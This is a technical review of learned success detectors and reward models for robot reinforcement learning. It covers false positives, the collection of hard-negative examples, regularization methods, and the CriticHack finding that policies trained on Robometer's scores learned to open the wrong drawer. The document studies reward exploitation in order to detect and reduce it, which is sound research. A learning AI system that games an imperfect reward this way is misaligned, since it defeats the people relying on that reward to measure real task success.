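After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the policy trained with Robometer succeeded in 85% of 20 trials and the one trained with RoboReward in 55%. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to RoboReward often giving its top score to unrelated actions, such as picking up the wrong object. Each of these scores rewarded the mistake and ended the episode before the arm could correct it.

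A second experiment had two stages. The arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. When the reward model detected success in the first stage, the software moved on to the second. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. A false positive in the first stage would give the wrong reward and also send the arm to fetch the lid while the corn was still outside the pot.

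False positives probably interfered with learning in these tasks, but the results don't show that the policies exploited the detector, because there are no error counts from before and after training. In the bowl task, true success rose by 35 percentage points despite the errors. The difference between 85% and 55% is also uncertain with so few trials. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. The gap in the two-stage task is much harder to explain by chance in the trials, although results might vary between training runs.

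The set-up may also have put RoboReward at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained it to grade finished episodes, but here it was used during an episode to determine whether to stop. Liang and colleagues also used the 4-billion-parameter version, which has a larger average error on the RoboReward benchmark than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.845 against 0.665), although the smaller version did slightly better on their own test of ranking failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

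The training data for both reward models included videos that didn't match their instructions. For RoboReward, Lee and colleagues took recordings of successful attempts and wrote new instructions that those attempts didn't satisfy. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues paired instructions with videos of other tasks and labeled the progress as zero. RoboReward's errors on the cluttered table show that such examples don't guarantee correct judgments about objects in a new scene.

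### One reward model, four sets of results

Researchers usually compare their detector with others under conditions they chose. Four of these comparisons include RoboReward, and its results differ greatly between them.

| Experiment | Starting policy | True success with RoboReward | True success with the paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, two real tasks | Pretrained, 5% and 10% success | 50% and 80% | Same (RoboReward is their model) |
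| Liang and colleagues, two real tasks | Pretrained, 20% success on each | 55% and 20% | 85% and 70% |
| *SOLE-R1*, 40 tasks | Random actions | Near zero outside Meta-World | At least 50% on 24 tasks |
| Gumbsch and colleagues, four simulated tasks | Helped by demonstrations | Near zero | Close to the true-reward result on some tasks |

A policy that starts with random actions spends much of its early training in states that rarely appear in demonstrations. A pretrained policy starts with behavior closer to what the task requires and sometimes succeeds, which gives the detector real successes to reward. The experiments also differ in their tasks, cameras, learning algorithms and reward timing. RoboReward's near-zero results therefore don't contradict its success on Lee and colleagues' robot, and they don't show that policies exploited it.

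*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, found in a search that ended in July 2026. It reported that claims about a reward model's resistance to exploitation came from the model's own developers, and that no shared benchmark compared how exploitable the models were. Luo and colleagues, a separate group, later tested Robometer and got a less favourable result than its own paper did. They found that training on Robometer's scores made a robot open the wrong drawer more often, even as true success rose.

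## Collecting success and failure examples for the detector

Several of the false rewards in these experiments went to kinds of failure missing from the detector's training data. When a project trains its own classifier, one person often chooses and records the examples in a few minutes, before the policy first attempts the task.

### The basic recipe

Johannsmeier and Narang built their detectors for inserting memory modules using a recipe from HIL-SERL, a system that trains robots on precise jobs such as motherboard assembly while a person watches and corrects them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, also label images with a button. The operator drives the arm with a SpaceMouse, a three-dimensional joystick, and clicks it to mark a success. Ten runs of about ten seconds each give roughly 200 images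 of success and 1,000 of failure, and the whole process takes around five minutes.

The software crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128×128 pixels. The detector has the same design as Johannsmeier and Narang's, a two-layer network on top of a pretrained ResNet-10 image network. Accuracy on evaluation images ranged from 95% to 99% across the tasks.

Those figures are less reassuring than they look. With five failures for every success, a detector that rejected every image would be 83% accurate. A small error rate per image can also mean a large one per episode, because the detector scores every step and many HIL-SERL episodes last up to 100 steps. If it wrongly accepted 1% of failure images at random, 63% of failed 100-step episodes would contain at least one false reward. The real share would be lower, because errors on neighbouring images tend to occur together.

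The detector doesn't have to use the same cameras as the policy. To plug in a USB cable, the policy used two wrist cameras and a side camera, while the detector used only a side view. HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* suggests a separate camera or a zoomed-in crop when success is hard to see.

Labelling with a button is quick but imprecise. At ten images per second, an operator who clicks half a second late labels five images of a finished task as failures, and one who clicks early labels an unfinished insertion as a success. Both mistakes mislabel the images closest to the boundary between success and failure. Holding the arm still just before and after completion, or discarding the images around each click, would avoid most of these errors. Images from the same run are also similar, so 200 success images from ten runs show only about ten different completions.

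### Why random failures teach little

Suppose a memory module is fully seated at a depth of 5 mm, and every recorded failure shows it in the air above the slot. A detector that accepts any depth over 1 mm fits these examples perfectly, and so does one that accepts only depths over 4.9 mm. A thousand more images of the module in the air would not distinguish them, but a single failure at 4 mm would rule out every threshold below that.

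If the detector accepts 2 mm, training will push the policy towards that depth. The last few millimetres need the most force and precision, and later rewards count for less, so stopping at 2 mm earns more reward than finishing the insertion. If the episode also ends at the first reward, the robot never practises the rest of it.

The training loss leads to the same conclusion. With cross-entropy, a failure image corrects the detector in proportion to the score the detector currently gives it. A half-inserted module that scores 0.6 has 600 times the influence of a module in the air that scores 0.001. Once the detector confidently rejects a kind of failure, training on more examples of it barely changes the detector.

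The detector still needs some failure examples that are far from success, because it can give almost any score to states unlike its training data. The HIL-SERL team recommends recording the module in various places around the workspace, and cites false rewards for a module held in the air as an example of an error to correct.

### Adding failures that look like success

Hard negatives are failures chosen because they resemble success. For memory modules, the HIL-SERL team stages attempts at the wrong place on the motherboard, insertions that stop halfway, and a module held right next to the slot. For the USB cable, the operator also plugs it fully into the wrong port. Johannsmeier and Narang include incomplete insertions, modules with one end lower than the other, contact at the wrong slot, and other slight misalignments. Because their detector is frozen, it is never trained on failures missing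 from this set.

Hard negatives should also come from the same surroundings as the successes. In *Visual Backtracking Teleoperation* (Brandfonbrener, Tu and colleagues, 2022), a robot has to pick up a T-shirt. If a pen lies on the table in the failure recordings but not in the success recordings, a model can separate the two by looking for the pen. The operators therefore failed, recovered and succeeded within a single run, which kept the background, lighting and shirt the same. With an hour of such data, the robot succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 66% after an hour of purely successful demonstrations. The two policies used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The model being trained predicted future reward instead of detecting success, but the problem with the pen applies to both kinds of model.

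Johannsmeier and Narang write that hard negatives reduce false positives, but they don't report results for a detector trained without them. Their final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials, and HIL-SERL's reached 100% on every task, so a detector made this way can be good enough. In both projects, though, people supplied at least 20 demonstrations per task, and on most tasks an operator also took over when the policy went wrong. A robot practising alone would have had more time to find the detector's mistakes.

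Lee and colleagues tested the effect of near-misses, which they made by cutting successful videos short before the task was complete. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward without these clips, its average error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.075 points on the five-point scale. They also trained a version whose only failure examples were real ones from RoboArena, a project that tests robot policies at several sites. It judged other RoboArena episodes about as well as the full model but did not generalise to the rest of the benchmark, so real failures from one source didn't replace a broad range of artificial ones.

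Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that artificial failures made by altering successes can't faithfully represent the failures that arise when a policy keeps reacting to the results of its own actions. They tested several ways of giving failure examples to GVL, a method that asks a general-purpose vision-language model (here GPT-5) to rate a robot's progress. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved GVL's ranking of attempts by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up and pushing objects. On pouring and tool use, the ranking improved by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a score for every moment of the failed attempt.

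### Four sources of failures compared

A project with limited time has to choose between a few realistic failures and many that are easy to produce. *The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026) compared four sources of failure examples on five tasks with a real robot arm: putting a spoon on a plate, putting tape in a box, taking the lid off a pot, pouring from a cup and stacking cups.

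| Source | How the failures are made | Relative cost per episode | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guided robot | An operator moves the arm through a failure, puts the objects back and replays the motion on camera | Highest | 5 |
| Policy rollouts | The pretrained policy π₀ attempts the task | About half as much | 20 |
| Human video | A person does the task wrongly by hand in the same scene | Much lower, with no robot needed | 20 |
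| Simulation | Software alters a successful attempt in a 3D copy of the scene | Almost nothing once the scene exists | 30 |

Each set except the policy rollouts included one success. People gave every real episode a credit between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.2. In simulation, the software gave 0.2 for each of five stages completed in order, such as gripping the object and lifting it.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used each source to adapt a separate copy of the 4-billion-parameter Robometer. They then trained the robot on three of the tasks with each copy and with the original Robometer, steering π₀ as in the earlier Robometer experiments. Each training run lasted 10,000 steps and was followed by 20 blind trials in random order.

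Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73.3% with the adapted copies. Hand-guided failures gave the highest average, but their lead over the sources that take less effort may be luck. The highest and lowest averages among the adapted copies correspond to 44 and 36 successes in 60 trials, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. Each condition also seems to have had only one training run.

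Adapting the model helped more on some tasks than on others. Removing the lid was easy to judge, and all the models' scores jumped when the lid came off. Training with the original Robometer led to 80% success on this task, and training with the adapted copies led to between 70% and 100%. On pouring, the original scored a failed attempt's progress at 0.77 because of the cup's motion alone, while a person scored it at 0.4. Training with the original led to 35% success on pouring, compared with 60% for the copy adapted on simulated failures.

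On cup stacking, training with the original Robometer reduced success from 45% to 5%. The scene already contained some stacked cups, and the model predicted about 50% progress before the robot had moved any. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues conclude that it was rewarding the scene instead of progress on the task. The drop doesn't prove exploitation, because the misplaced reward may have hidden the difference between useful and useless actions.

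In all of these runs, the reward combined Robometer's output with a person's judgment of whether the episode succeeded, which added −1 for every step and 0 for a successful ending. The policy that learned to stack cups worse therefore did so despite correct success labels, which shows how much harm a bad progress score can do. The adapted copies never had to tell success from failure on their own, so a project that wants to do without the human labels can't assume it would see the same gains.

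### More data and better test scores

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues also tested the reward models on 250 recorded episodes, 50 per task, that people had given credits. The episodes came from two other policies, π₀.₅ and MolmoAct2, so the reward models had to judge failures by policies absent from their adaptation data.

Each of the four sources improved Robometer when it supplied five episodes per task. Hand-guided failures helped most, followed by human video, which helped more than policy rollouts even though it shows a hand instead of a robot arm. GVL, this time using GPT-4o, barely changed with five examples in its prompt. The larger gains in Tian and colleagues' experiments may come from the newer model or from the more detailed scores in their examples.

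Larger datasets often made Robometer worse. Ten policy rollouts per task worked as well as five hand-guided episodes, but with twenty the model did worse than with no adaptation. Simulated failures helped up to ten per task, but 25 to 30 also left the model worse than the original. Human video made about the same difference at every size. The number of training steps grew with the number of episodes, so longer training might have caused the decline instead of the data. Realistic rendering mattered only for the larger sets. At five episodes per task, plain untextured scenes worked as well as detailed copies of the real one, but at ten the plain scenes made the model worse than the original.

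Scores on the 250 episodes were a poor guide to which reward would train the best policy. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, the trained policy's success had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's ability to rank attempts, and only 0.24 with its AUROC. Fifteen combinations are too few to rule out either no relationship or a strong one. The ranking score was poor for the original Robometer on cup stacking, the only case where the resulting policy was poor too. But the scores didn't reveal the value of the simulated failures for pouring, where the adapted model's predictions looked much like the original's but led to a much better policy. Testing on recorded episodes can therefore help reject a very bad detector, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between reasonable ones.

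### Choosing what to record

The best failures to stage first are those one small step short of success. The policy will pass through them on its way to the goal, and a detector trained without them won't have learned to reject them. Correct-looking actions in the wrong place come next, and a few examples from the rest of the workspace can follow.

| Kind of failure | Memory module | Mug on a coaster |
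|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Halfway into the slot | Half over the coaster's edge |
| Uneven | One end lower than the other | Leaning against the edge |
| Close but not in place | Held right beside the slot | Held just above the coaster |
| Wrong place | In the neighbouring slot | On a different coaster |
| Far away | In the air above the motherboard | Elsewhere on the table |

The scripts that Thiruvenkadam and colleagues used to generate simulated failures are a useful second checklist for tasks that involve moving an object. In these scripts, the robot stops before a stage begins, fails to grip, knocks the object, moves too little, halts partway, releases too early or aims slightly off target. An operator could act out each of these failures at different stages of the task. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) offers a much larger collection, with 124,354 robot recordings across 85 tasks, and classifies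 failures by type, outcome and the state of any recovery. On five tasks, policies trained with a reward model that also predicted information about the failure did better than policies rewarded only for completing the task.

There is less evidence on how many failures to record. HIL-SERL's published recipe has five failure images for every success, its walkthrough recommends two or three, and Johannsmeier and Narang used two. An example in RLinf's *Real-World RL with Franka (Reward Model)*, part of the documentation for a robot-training toolkit, uses three. None of these sources compares different ratios. The kinds of failure probably matter more than their exact number, and ten short recordings of half-inserted modules from different starting positions are likely to teach the detector more than one long recording.

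The ratio of failures to successes does affect what a score means. If a detector's scores match the true frequencies in its training data, going from two failures per success to five, with the same mix of failure types, divides the odds of success by 2.5, so an image that scored 0.85 would score about 0.69. A threshold copied from another project may therefore be too strict or too lenient for a dataset with a different ratio.

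For a pretrained reward model such as Robometer, five to ten episodes per task is a reasonable starting point, with a check on separate recordings before adding more. The drop at larger sizes may not apply to a small classifier, which has to learn the task almost from nothing. HIL-SERL's walkthrough shows how to tell when such a classifier needs more data. While recording the 20 demonstrations for the policy, the operator watches for episodes that end with a reward before the task is done, and for completed tasks that earn none. For each error, the team strongly recommends adding more examples of the same situation before changing the threshold. A skilled operator rarely makes mistakes, so it makes sense to include some deliberately bad attempts.

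Even a careful list will miss some failures. People stage the mistakes they can think of, and they move the arm more smoothly than an untrained policy does, so they may never jam a module in at an angle while the gripper blocks the camera. A list built around a single object can also leave out the right action on the wrong object, such as opening the wrong drawer, which Luo and colleagues found in their CriticHack experiments. Recording 20 or so attempts by the starting policy will catch some of these cases before training begins. Others will appear only as the policy changes, so those examples have to be collected during training.

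## Regularizing the detector

Even a careful set of staged failures leaves gaps between its examples. Regularization limits how sharply or arbitrarily the detector's score can change there. One way to write such a limit is

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ K × ‖s − s′‖,

where g(s) is the detector's score for image s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two images, and K is the steepest slope allowed. Mathematicians call a function that obeys this rule Lipschitz continuous.

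Papers often conflate two reasons for limiting a detector's slope. One is to give a flat reward a gentler slope, which makes it easier to learn from. The other is to reduce false positives, which a slope limit can do near a labelled failure. If the failure scores 0.05 and the maximum slope K is 1, an image at a distance of 0.2 can't score above 0.25. An image at a distance of 1 can still have any score, so the limit doesn't prevent errors in states far from all the examples.

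### Mixup

Mixup trains the detector on blends of two examples. The software picks images sᵢ and sⱼ with labels yᵢ and yⱼ (1 for success, 0 for failure) and computes

s̃ = λsᵢ + (1 − λ)sⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

It draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and a larger α makes values near one half more likely.

Suppose sᵢ shows the mug on the coaster, sⱼ shows it at the edge of the table, and λ is 0.7. Each pixel of the new image is 70% of the first image plus 30% of the second, and the target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The cross-entropy loss, −0.7 log g − 0.3 log(1 − g), is lowest when the detector's output g is exactly 0.7. An output of 0.99 would more than double the loss. An even blend has a target of 0.5, so the score has to change gradually between the two images instead of jumping.

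The blended image, though, shows a clear mug on the coaster and a faint one at the table's edge, rather than a single mug 70% of the way to the coaster. Mixup may therefore smooth the detector's score across blends of the two photographs without smoothing it across the frames of a real push.

Singh and colleagues chose mixup because a small change in an image can drastically change a neural network's output, which makes the reward almost as hard to learn from as a plain 0 or 1. In three simulated tasks, mixup with α = 1 greatly helped a robot open a cabinet door and pick up a tennis ball, but made it slightly worse at pushing a mug onto a coaster. They made this comparison while choosing their settings, and they report neither the size of the effects nor the number of false positives. The result therefore supports mixup only as a way to make some rewards easier to learn from.

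Mixup could reduce or increase false positives. A blend of two failures has a target of 0, which may remove stray high scores between them. Blending a success with a failure can widen the region that counts as success. Suppose the detector receives the mug's position instead of an image, and every failure example has the mug at its starting point while every success has it 30 cm away, at the centre of the coaster. With mixup, the best-fitting score is the distance travelled divided by 30 cm. This slope is ideal for learning to push if the score is used directly as the reward. But if the robot earns a reward of 1 whenever the score passes 0.85, it can stop at 25.5 cm, which is 4.5 cm short of the goal. The simulated mug task of Singh and colleagues requires the mug to be within 3 cm.

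Adding a failure example at 25 cm would help less than usual, because blends of the original examples still give that position a target of 0.83. These blends conflict less with the failure label when the inputs are camera images, because blending two images produces a double exposure, which looks different from a real mug at 25 cm.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds (c/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where w is the vector of the network's weights and c sets the strength. Early stopping ends training before the weights have grown large. Suppose the earlier detector that uses only the mug's distance x, in centimetres, has a single weight w and computes 1 / (1 + e^(−w(x − 25))). Its steepest slope is w/4. If the 25 cm threshold separates the training examples perfectly, a larger w always lowers the loss, so long training keeps making the jump from 0 to 1 steeper. Both methods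 make the jump more gradual by keeping w smaller.

Neither stops this detector from accepting a mug that has slid past the coaster. With w = 2, a mug on the coaster at 30 cm and one at 60 cm both score almost exactly 1. With w = 0.2, the score changes more gradually, but the mug on the coaster scores 0.73 and the one at 60 cm scores 0.999, so the policy gets a higher score for overshooting than for succeeding.

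*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-dimensional maze to illustrate how regularizing a classifier can produce a misleading reward. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the examples of success are in the bottom right. A classifier trained to convergence gave no useful signal along the way. Weight decay or early stopping made the reward smoother, but with misleading peaks where a policy could get stuck. For instance, a score that rises with straight-line closeness to the goal could lead the agent into a dead end. The paper uses this example to motivate a method based on the classifier's uncertainty.

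### Image augmentation

Augmentation trains the detector on altered copies of each image while keeping the label. Training minimises the average of L(g(T(s)), y), where T is a random change such as a crop or a shift in brightness. This makes the score less likely to depend on those changes. For example, if someone recorded all the successes in the afternoon, varying the brightness makes it harder for the detector to use sunlight as a sign of success. But augmentation can't replace missing kinds of failure, because no change in brightness turns a picture of an upright cup into one of a cup on its side.

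The best measurements of regularization's effect come from adversarial imitation learning, in which a detector learns to distinguish an expert's demonstrations from the policy's attempts, and the policy earns reward when its behaviour looks like the expert's. Both keep training throughout. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) used this method to train a simulated arm from images. To regularize the detector, they varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, cropped and flipped them, added noise, and used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

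Without these measures, the detector overfitted from the start and the policy never learned to lift an object. With them, the policy learned to lift, but the detector began to overfit after 10 million steps on a harder task, stacking one cube on another. Xu and Denil also tested the regularized detector for the lifting task on held-out recordings. It accepted almost none of the failures at any point in training, but it accepted fewer and fewer of the expert's successes, so overfitting caused false negatives here. Augmentation probably helped by keeping the reward from vanishing, not by removing false positives.

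Augmentation can create false positives if it changes an image so that the original label is no longer correct. For example, if the task is to open the left drawer, flipping an image of a success shows the right drawer open but keeps the label "success". Flipping doesn't cause this problem when the task is to lift an object, because the mirror image still shows a success. Large colour changes cause the same problem when colour identifies the object.

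### Gradient penalties and spectral normalization

A gradient penalty charges the detector directly for its slope. Training minimises

L + c × average of (‖∇g(s)‖ − k)²,

where ‖∇g(s)‖ measures how steeply the score changes around input s, k is the desired slope, usually 1, and c sets the penalty's strength. The original version takes the average over points on straight lines between real and generated examples, which in this setting means between the expert's states and the policy's. Spectral normalization limits the slope through the weights instead. It divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. With common activation functions, the whole network then has a slope of at most 1.

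In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020) tested a gradient penalty and spectral normalization on simulated walking, hopping and balancing robots. With off-policy learning, policies trained without the gradient penalty earned almost no true reward. Spectral normalization helped slightly, and adding randomized success labels helped considerably more, but the policies remained far below the expert. With the gradient penalty, they came close to it. With on-policy learning, policies reached top performance even without the penalty, though adding it sped up learning on three of the five robots.

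Blondé and colleagues attribute the difference to how off-policy algorithms estimate future reward. Each estimate builds on another estimate, so a narrow peak in the reward becomes a narrow peak in predicted future reward, and the policy overfits to it. They were most concerned about peaks at the expert's own states, where a high score is correct, so here too smoothing mainly made a correct reward easier to use.

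In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on 10 simulated tasks with randomly varied settings. Spectral normalization was the best regularizer overall, but gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay worked almost as well. On the four easiest tasks, policies did very well with no explicit regularization. Blondé and colleagues also used the robots from these four tasks in their experiments, so a gradient penalty isn't strictly necessary even for off-policy learning. The detector's learning rate may partly explain this result. Unregularized detectors did best with a rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training itself regularizes the detector.

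Regularization helped more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained policy. This matters for robot detectors because people usually record the success examples. The best weight-decay coefficient, 10, was much larger than usual in supervised learning, so a default copied from image classification may be too weak.

Both studies measured true reward in simulation, so the improvements were real, but neither counted false positives. Their detectors kept training on the policy's latest behaviour, which would correct many false positives even without regularization. A frozen detector gets no such correction, so the methods may rank differently for it. There is little evidence from physical robots. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization appeared to make training more stable and that a penalty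 on large weights seemed to help on a real robot, but it did not test either rigorously.

### Limits on capacity and information

A small network has fewer ways to separate its examples than a large one. In Orsini and colleagues' experiments, detectors with a single hidden layer worked best on every task. Luo and colleagues' HIL-SERL detectors and Johannsmeier and Narang's later ones have small trainable networks, which limits their capacity, and training for only 100 steps works as early stopping. Johannsmeier and Narang list neither mixup nor a gradient penalty among their settings.

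An information bottleneck limits what the detector can use from each image. The network turns image s into a noisy code z and computes the score from z alone. Training adds a penalty of β × KL(p(z|s)‖q(z)), where p(z|s) is the distribution of codes for that image, q(z) is a reference distribution shared by all images, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Every detail that affects the code adds to the penalty, so training pushes the detector to ignore lighting and other irrelevant features.

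But limiting how much information the detector keeps can also make it ignore relevant details that the training examples don't require. If every failure example shows all the drawers closed, the detector can separate failures from successes by checking whether any drawer is open. It doesn't need to record which one, so a tight limit makes it more likely to discard that detail and accept the wrong drawer.

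### Near-misses and wrong objects

Reward labels can also be smoothed over time. *DexWAC* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for controlling robot hands that also predicts reward. In each successful episode, the reward was spread over the last 49 observations, with weights proportional to exp(−k²/(2 × 16²)) for an observation k steps before the end. In a test on 400 simulated episodes, 266 of them successful, the model recognised more of the successful final states on all eight tasks than a version trained on 0 and 1 labels did.

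A final state counted as recognised if the prediction exceeded half the target for that state. The same formula also sets targets above that threshold for the 18 observations before the end, when the task isn't finished yet, so a model that learned the targets perfectly would accept all 18. Liu and colleagues point out that their test doesn't measure false positives and that the two versions also differed in other training settings.

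Accepting more false positives to get fewer false negatives can be a bad trade. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) describes an experiment that randomly turned some negative rewards positive or some positive rewards negative. The false positives slowed learning much more than the false negatives did.

Smoothing does not fix a detector that confuses two objects. Suppose an image of the right mug on the coaster scores 0.9, and an image of the wrong mug there is only 0.3 away because only a small patch of pixels differs. If the detector's Lipschitz constant is limited to K = 1, the wrong mug must score at least 0.6. Tightening the limit to K = 0.5 raises that minimum to 0.75, which forces the two scores closer together. The detector needs labelled examples to learn to score the images differently.

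In the CriticHack drawer task, Luo and colleagues found that Robometer's success test, with a threshold of 0.6, accepted 89% of the episodes in which the robot opened the wrong drawer but only 73% of the real successes. Smoothing the scores without changing their order would still favour the wrong drawer. The detector needs examples in which only the object is wrong. When Lee and colleagues removed all the artificial failures from RoboReward's training data, its average error rose to 1.450 points, compared with 1.075 when they removed only the shortened videos. The videos paired with instructions they didn't satisfy probably account for much of the difference.

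For a new detector, pretrained features, short training and mild changes to brightness and cropping are a reasonable start. If the policy gets too little signal and the reward uses the score itself instead of a threshold, mixup or a gradient penalty is worth trying. None of these experiments compared a frozen robot detector's false positives with and without regularization, so anyone who adds regularization to reduce them has to check that it does. A fair check sets each detector's threshold so that both accept the same share of real successes, say 90%, and then counts the near-misses and wrong-object failures each one accepts. With one fixed threshold, a method that only lowered every score would seem to remove false positives, but it would also reject more successes.

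## Testing a detector on the policy's own failures before training

A failure that the detector overrates does much more harm if training makes it more common. Luo and colleagues found in their CriticHack experiments that the starting policy's own attempts can show before training whether this will happen. They also found that a high AUROC and a rising success rate do not rule it out.

### The drawer experiment

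A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer was already partly open. An episode counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm failed the task and opened the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which the detectors never received.

The starting policy was a diffusion policy trained only on demonstrations. It produces each short series of movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. In 512 test episodes, the policy succeeded 88 times (17.2%) and opened the wrong drawer 72 times (14.1%). In most of the other 352 failures, it made little progress.

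Luo and colleagues trained copies of this policy with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for 5,040 episodes per run. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's success probability at the end of the episode, based on eight camera frames and the instruction "open the middle drawer". In five others, the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Further runs used RoboReward-8B or the reward recipe from the Robometer paper. The table gives the average changes in percentage points, measured on the same 512 starting conditions.

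| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

The rise of 1.6 points under the true reward is within the margin of error. Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9.2 points in all five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in any run with the true reward. In three more runs with each reward, the increases again did not overlap, so chance differences between training runs are unlikely to explain the gap.

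Robometer's published recipe subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the episode when Robometer detects success. In drawer episodes from a related experiment, Robometer detected success at step 236 of 300 on average when the arm had opened the wrong drawer, and at step 295 when it had succeeded. A policy could therefore get a higher total reward for opening the wrong drawer, because the episode would end sooner and fewer points would be subtracted.

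The success rate also included episodes with unwanted behaviour. It rose by 10.0 points over all eight Robometer runs, but in about half of the additional successes the arm had opened the upper drawer too. These episodes don't count as wrong-drawer failures because the arm completed the task.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with another starting policy, which had already received some training on scores from both detectors. Robometer training again raised success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-drawer failures (by 3.8 points). They then compared the outcomes from each starting condition before and after training. Across five runs, 302 episodes changed from other failures to successes, 189 from other failures to wrong-drawer failures, and only 45 from successes to wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly replaced failures that made little progress, so both rates could rise together.

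### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then tested the policies, without further training, on a real arm and a cabinet matched to the simulated one. They ran 120 trials with the starting policy and 120 for each reward, split equally among the three policies trained with that reward.

Training with Robometer raised success from 10.8% to 17.5%, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%, so after training the policies opened the wrong drawer more often than they completed the task. Training with the true reward raised success to 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures to only 10.0%. The difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

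This shows that the learned mistake wasn't specific to the simulator. But because these policies learned it in simulation, we can't tell how quickly it would develop during training on a physical robot.

### Why the AUROC looked good

On the starting policy's 512 episodes, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. But this figure combines two comparisons: successes against wrong-drawer failures, and successes against all other failures. If A is the overall AUROC, then

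A = λA_W + (1 − λ)A_N,

where A_W is the AUROC against wrong-drawer failures, A_N is the AUROC against other failures, and λ is the share of failures in which the arm opened the wrong drawer. The formula is exact because every pair of one success and one failure belongs to one of the two comparisons.

Here λ is 72/424, or 0.17. Robometer's AUROC against wrong-drawer failures was only 0.539, barely better than chance. Solving for the remaining term gives

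A_N = (0.850 − 0.17 × 0.539) / 0.83 = 0.91,

which agrees with the measured value of 0.914. Robometer could easily tell a success from an arm that had achieved little, and such failures made up 83% of the total. Even if it had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

Robometer did worse on the episodes from the other starting policy and the policies trained from it. Its AUROC was 0.372 against wrong-drawer failures, so it usually scored them above successes. Its overall AUROC was still 0.813 because its AUROC against other failures was 0.959.

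Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer's scores depended on which drawer the instruction named by scoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell close to zero. With "open the top drawer", episodes in which the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.747) than those in which it had opened the top one (0.602). The scores reflected whether the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer. RoboReward-8B failed in the same way.

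*TOPReward* provides further evidence that Robometer's scores depend only weakly on the instruction. The paper scored videos of 20 tasks under all 20 instructions, then rescaled the scores so that each video's scores and each instruction's scores added up to 1. The correct instruction received an average of 0.149 with Robometer and 0.420 with the paper's own method, compared with 0.05 by chance. Robometer's AUROC of 0.930 on the same benchmark did not reveal this weakness.

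Liang and colleagues had reason to expect better results, because in their own tests Robometer chose the video that matched the instruction in 97.6% of pairs from different tasks. But videos of different tasks can differ in the action as well as the object. A detector can distinguish pouring from opening a drawer without being able to identify which of three similar drawers the robot should open.

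Lee and colleagues tested reward models at different stages of training on three simulated tasks. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the models' accuracy on held-out episodes and the trained policies' success. However, this result is only about success, which also rose in the drawer experiment.

An even higher AUROC can hide the same problem if failures that look like successes are rare in the test data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.993 for an open vision-language success detector on 268 held-out robot attempts, 157 of them failures. If two of those failures involved the wrong object, the detector could rank those two against the successes no better than chance and still reach 0.993. Chen didn't test the detector as a reward for training policies.

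### The check, step by step

The check proposed by Luo and colleagues needs only the starting policy, the detector and a list of outcomes to look for.

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation task.
2. Label each episode as a success, a look-alike failure (such as opening the wrong drawer) or another failure. The simulator's state can supply the labels, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score each episode with the reward planned for training, including any step costs or early endings.
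4. Compare the mean score of the look-alike failures with the mean score of the outcomes they compete with. If the look-alikes score higher, expect training to make them more common.

Two outcomes compete if training can make one more common at the expense of the other. The comparison uses mean scores because they determine which outcomes become more common under weak optimisation.

On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other outcome, so its score should be compared with the mean for all episodes. Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all episodes. Wrong-drawer failures and successes both scored far above the overall mean, so the check predicts that both will become more common during training.

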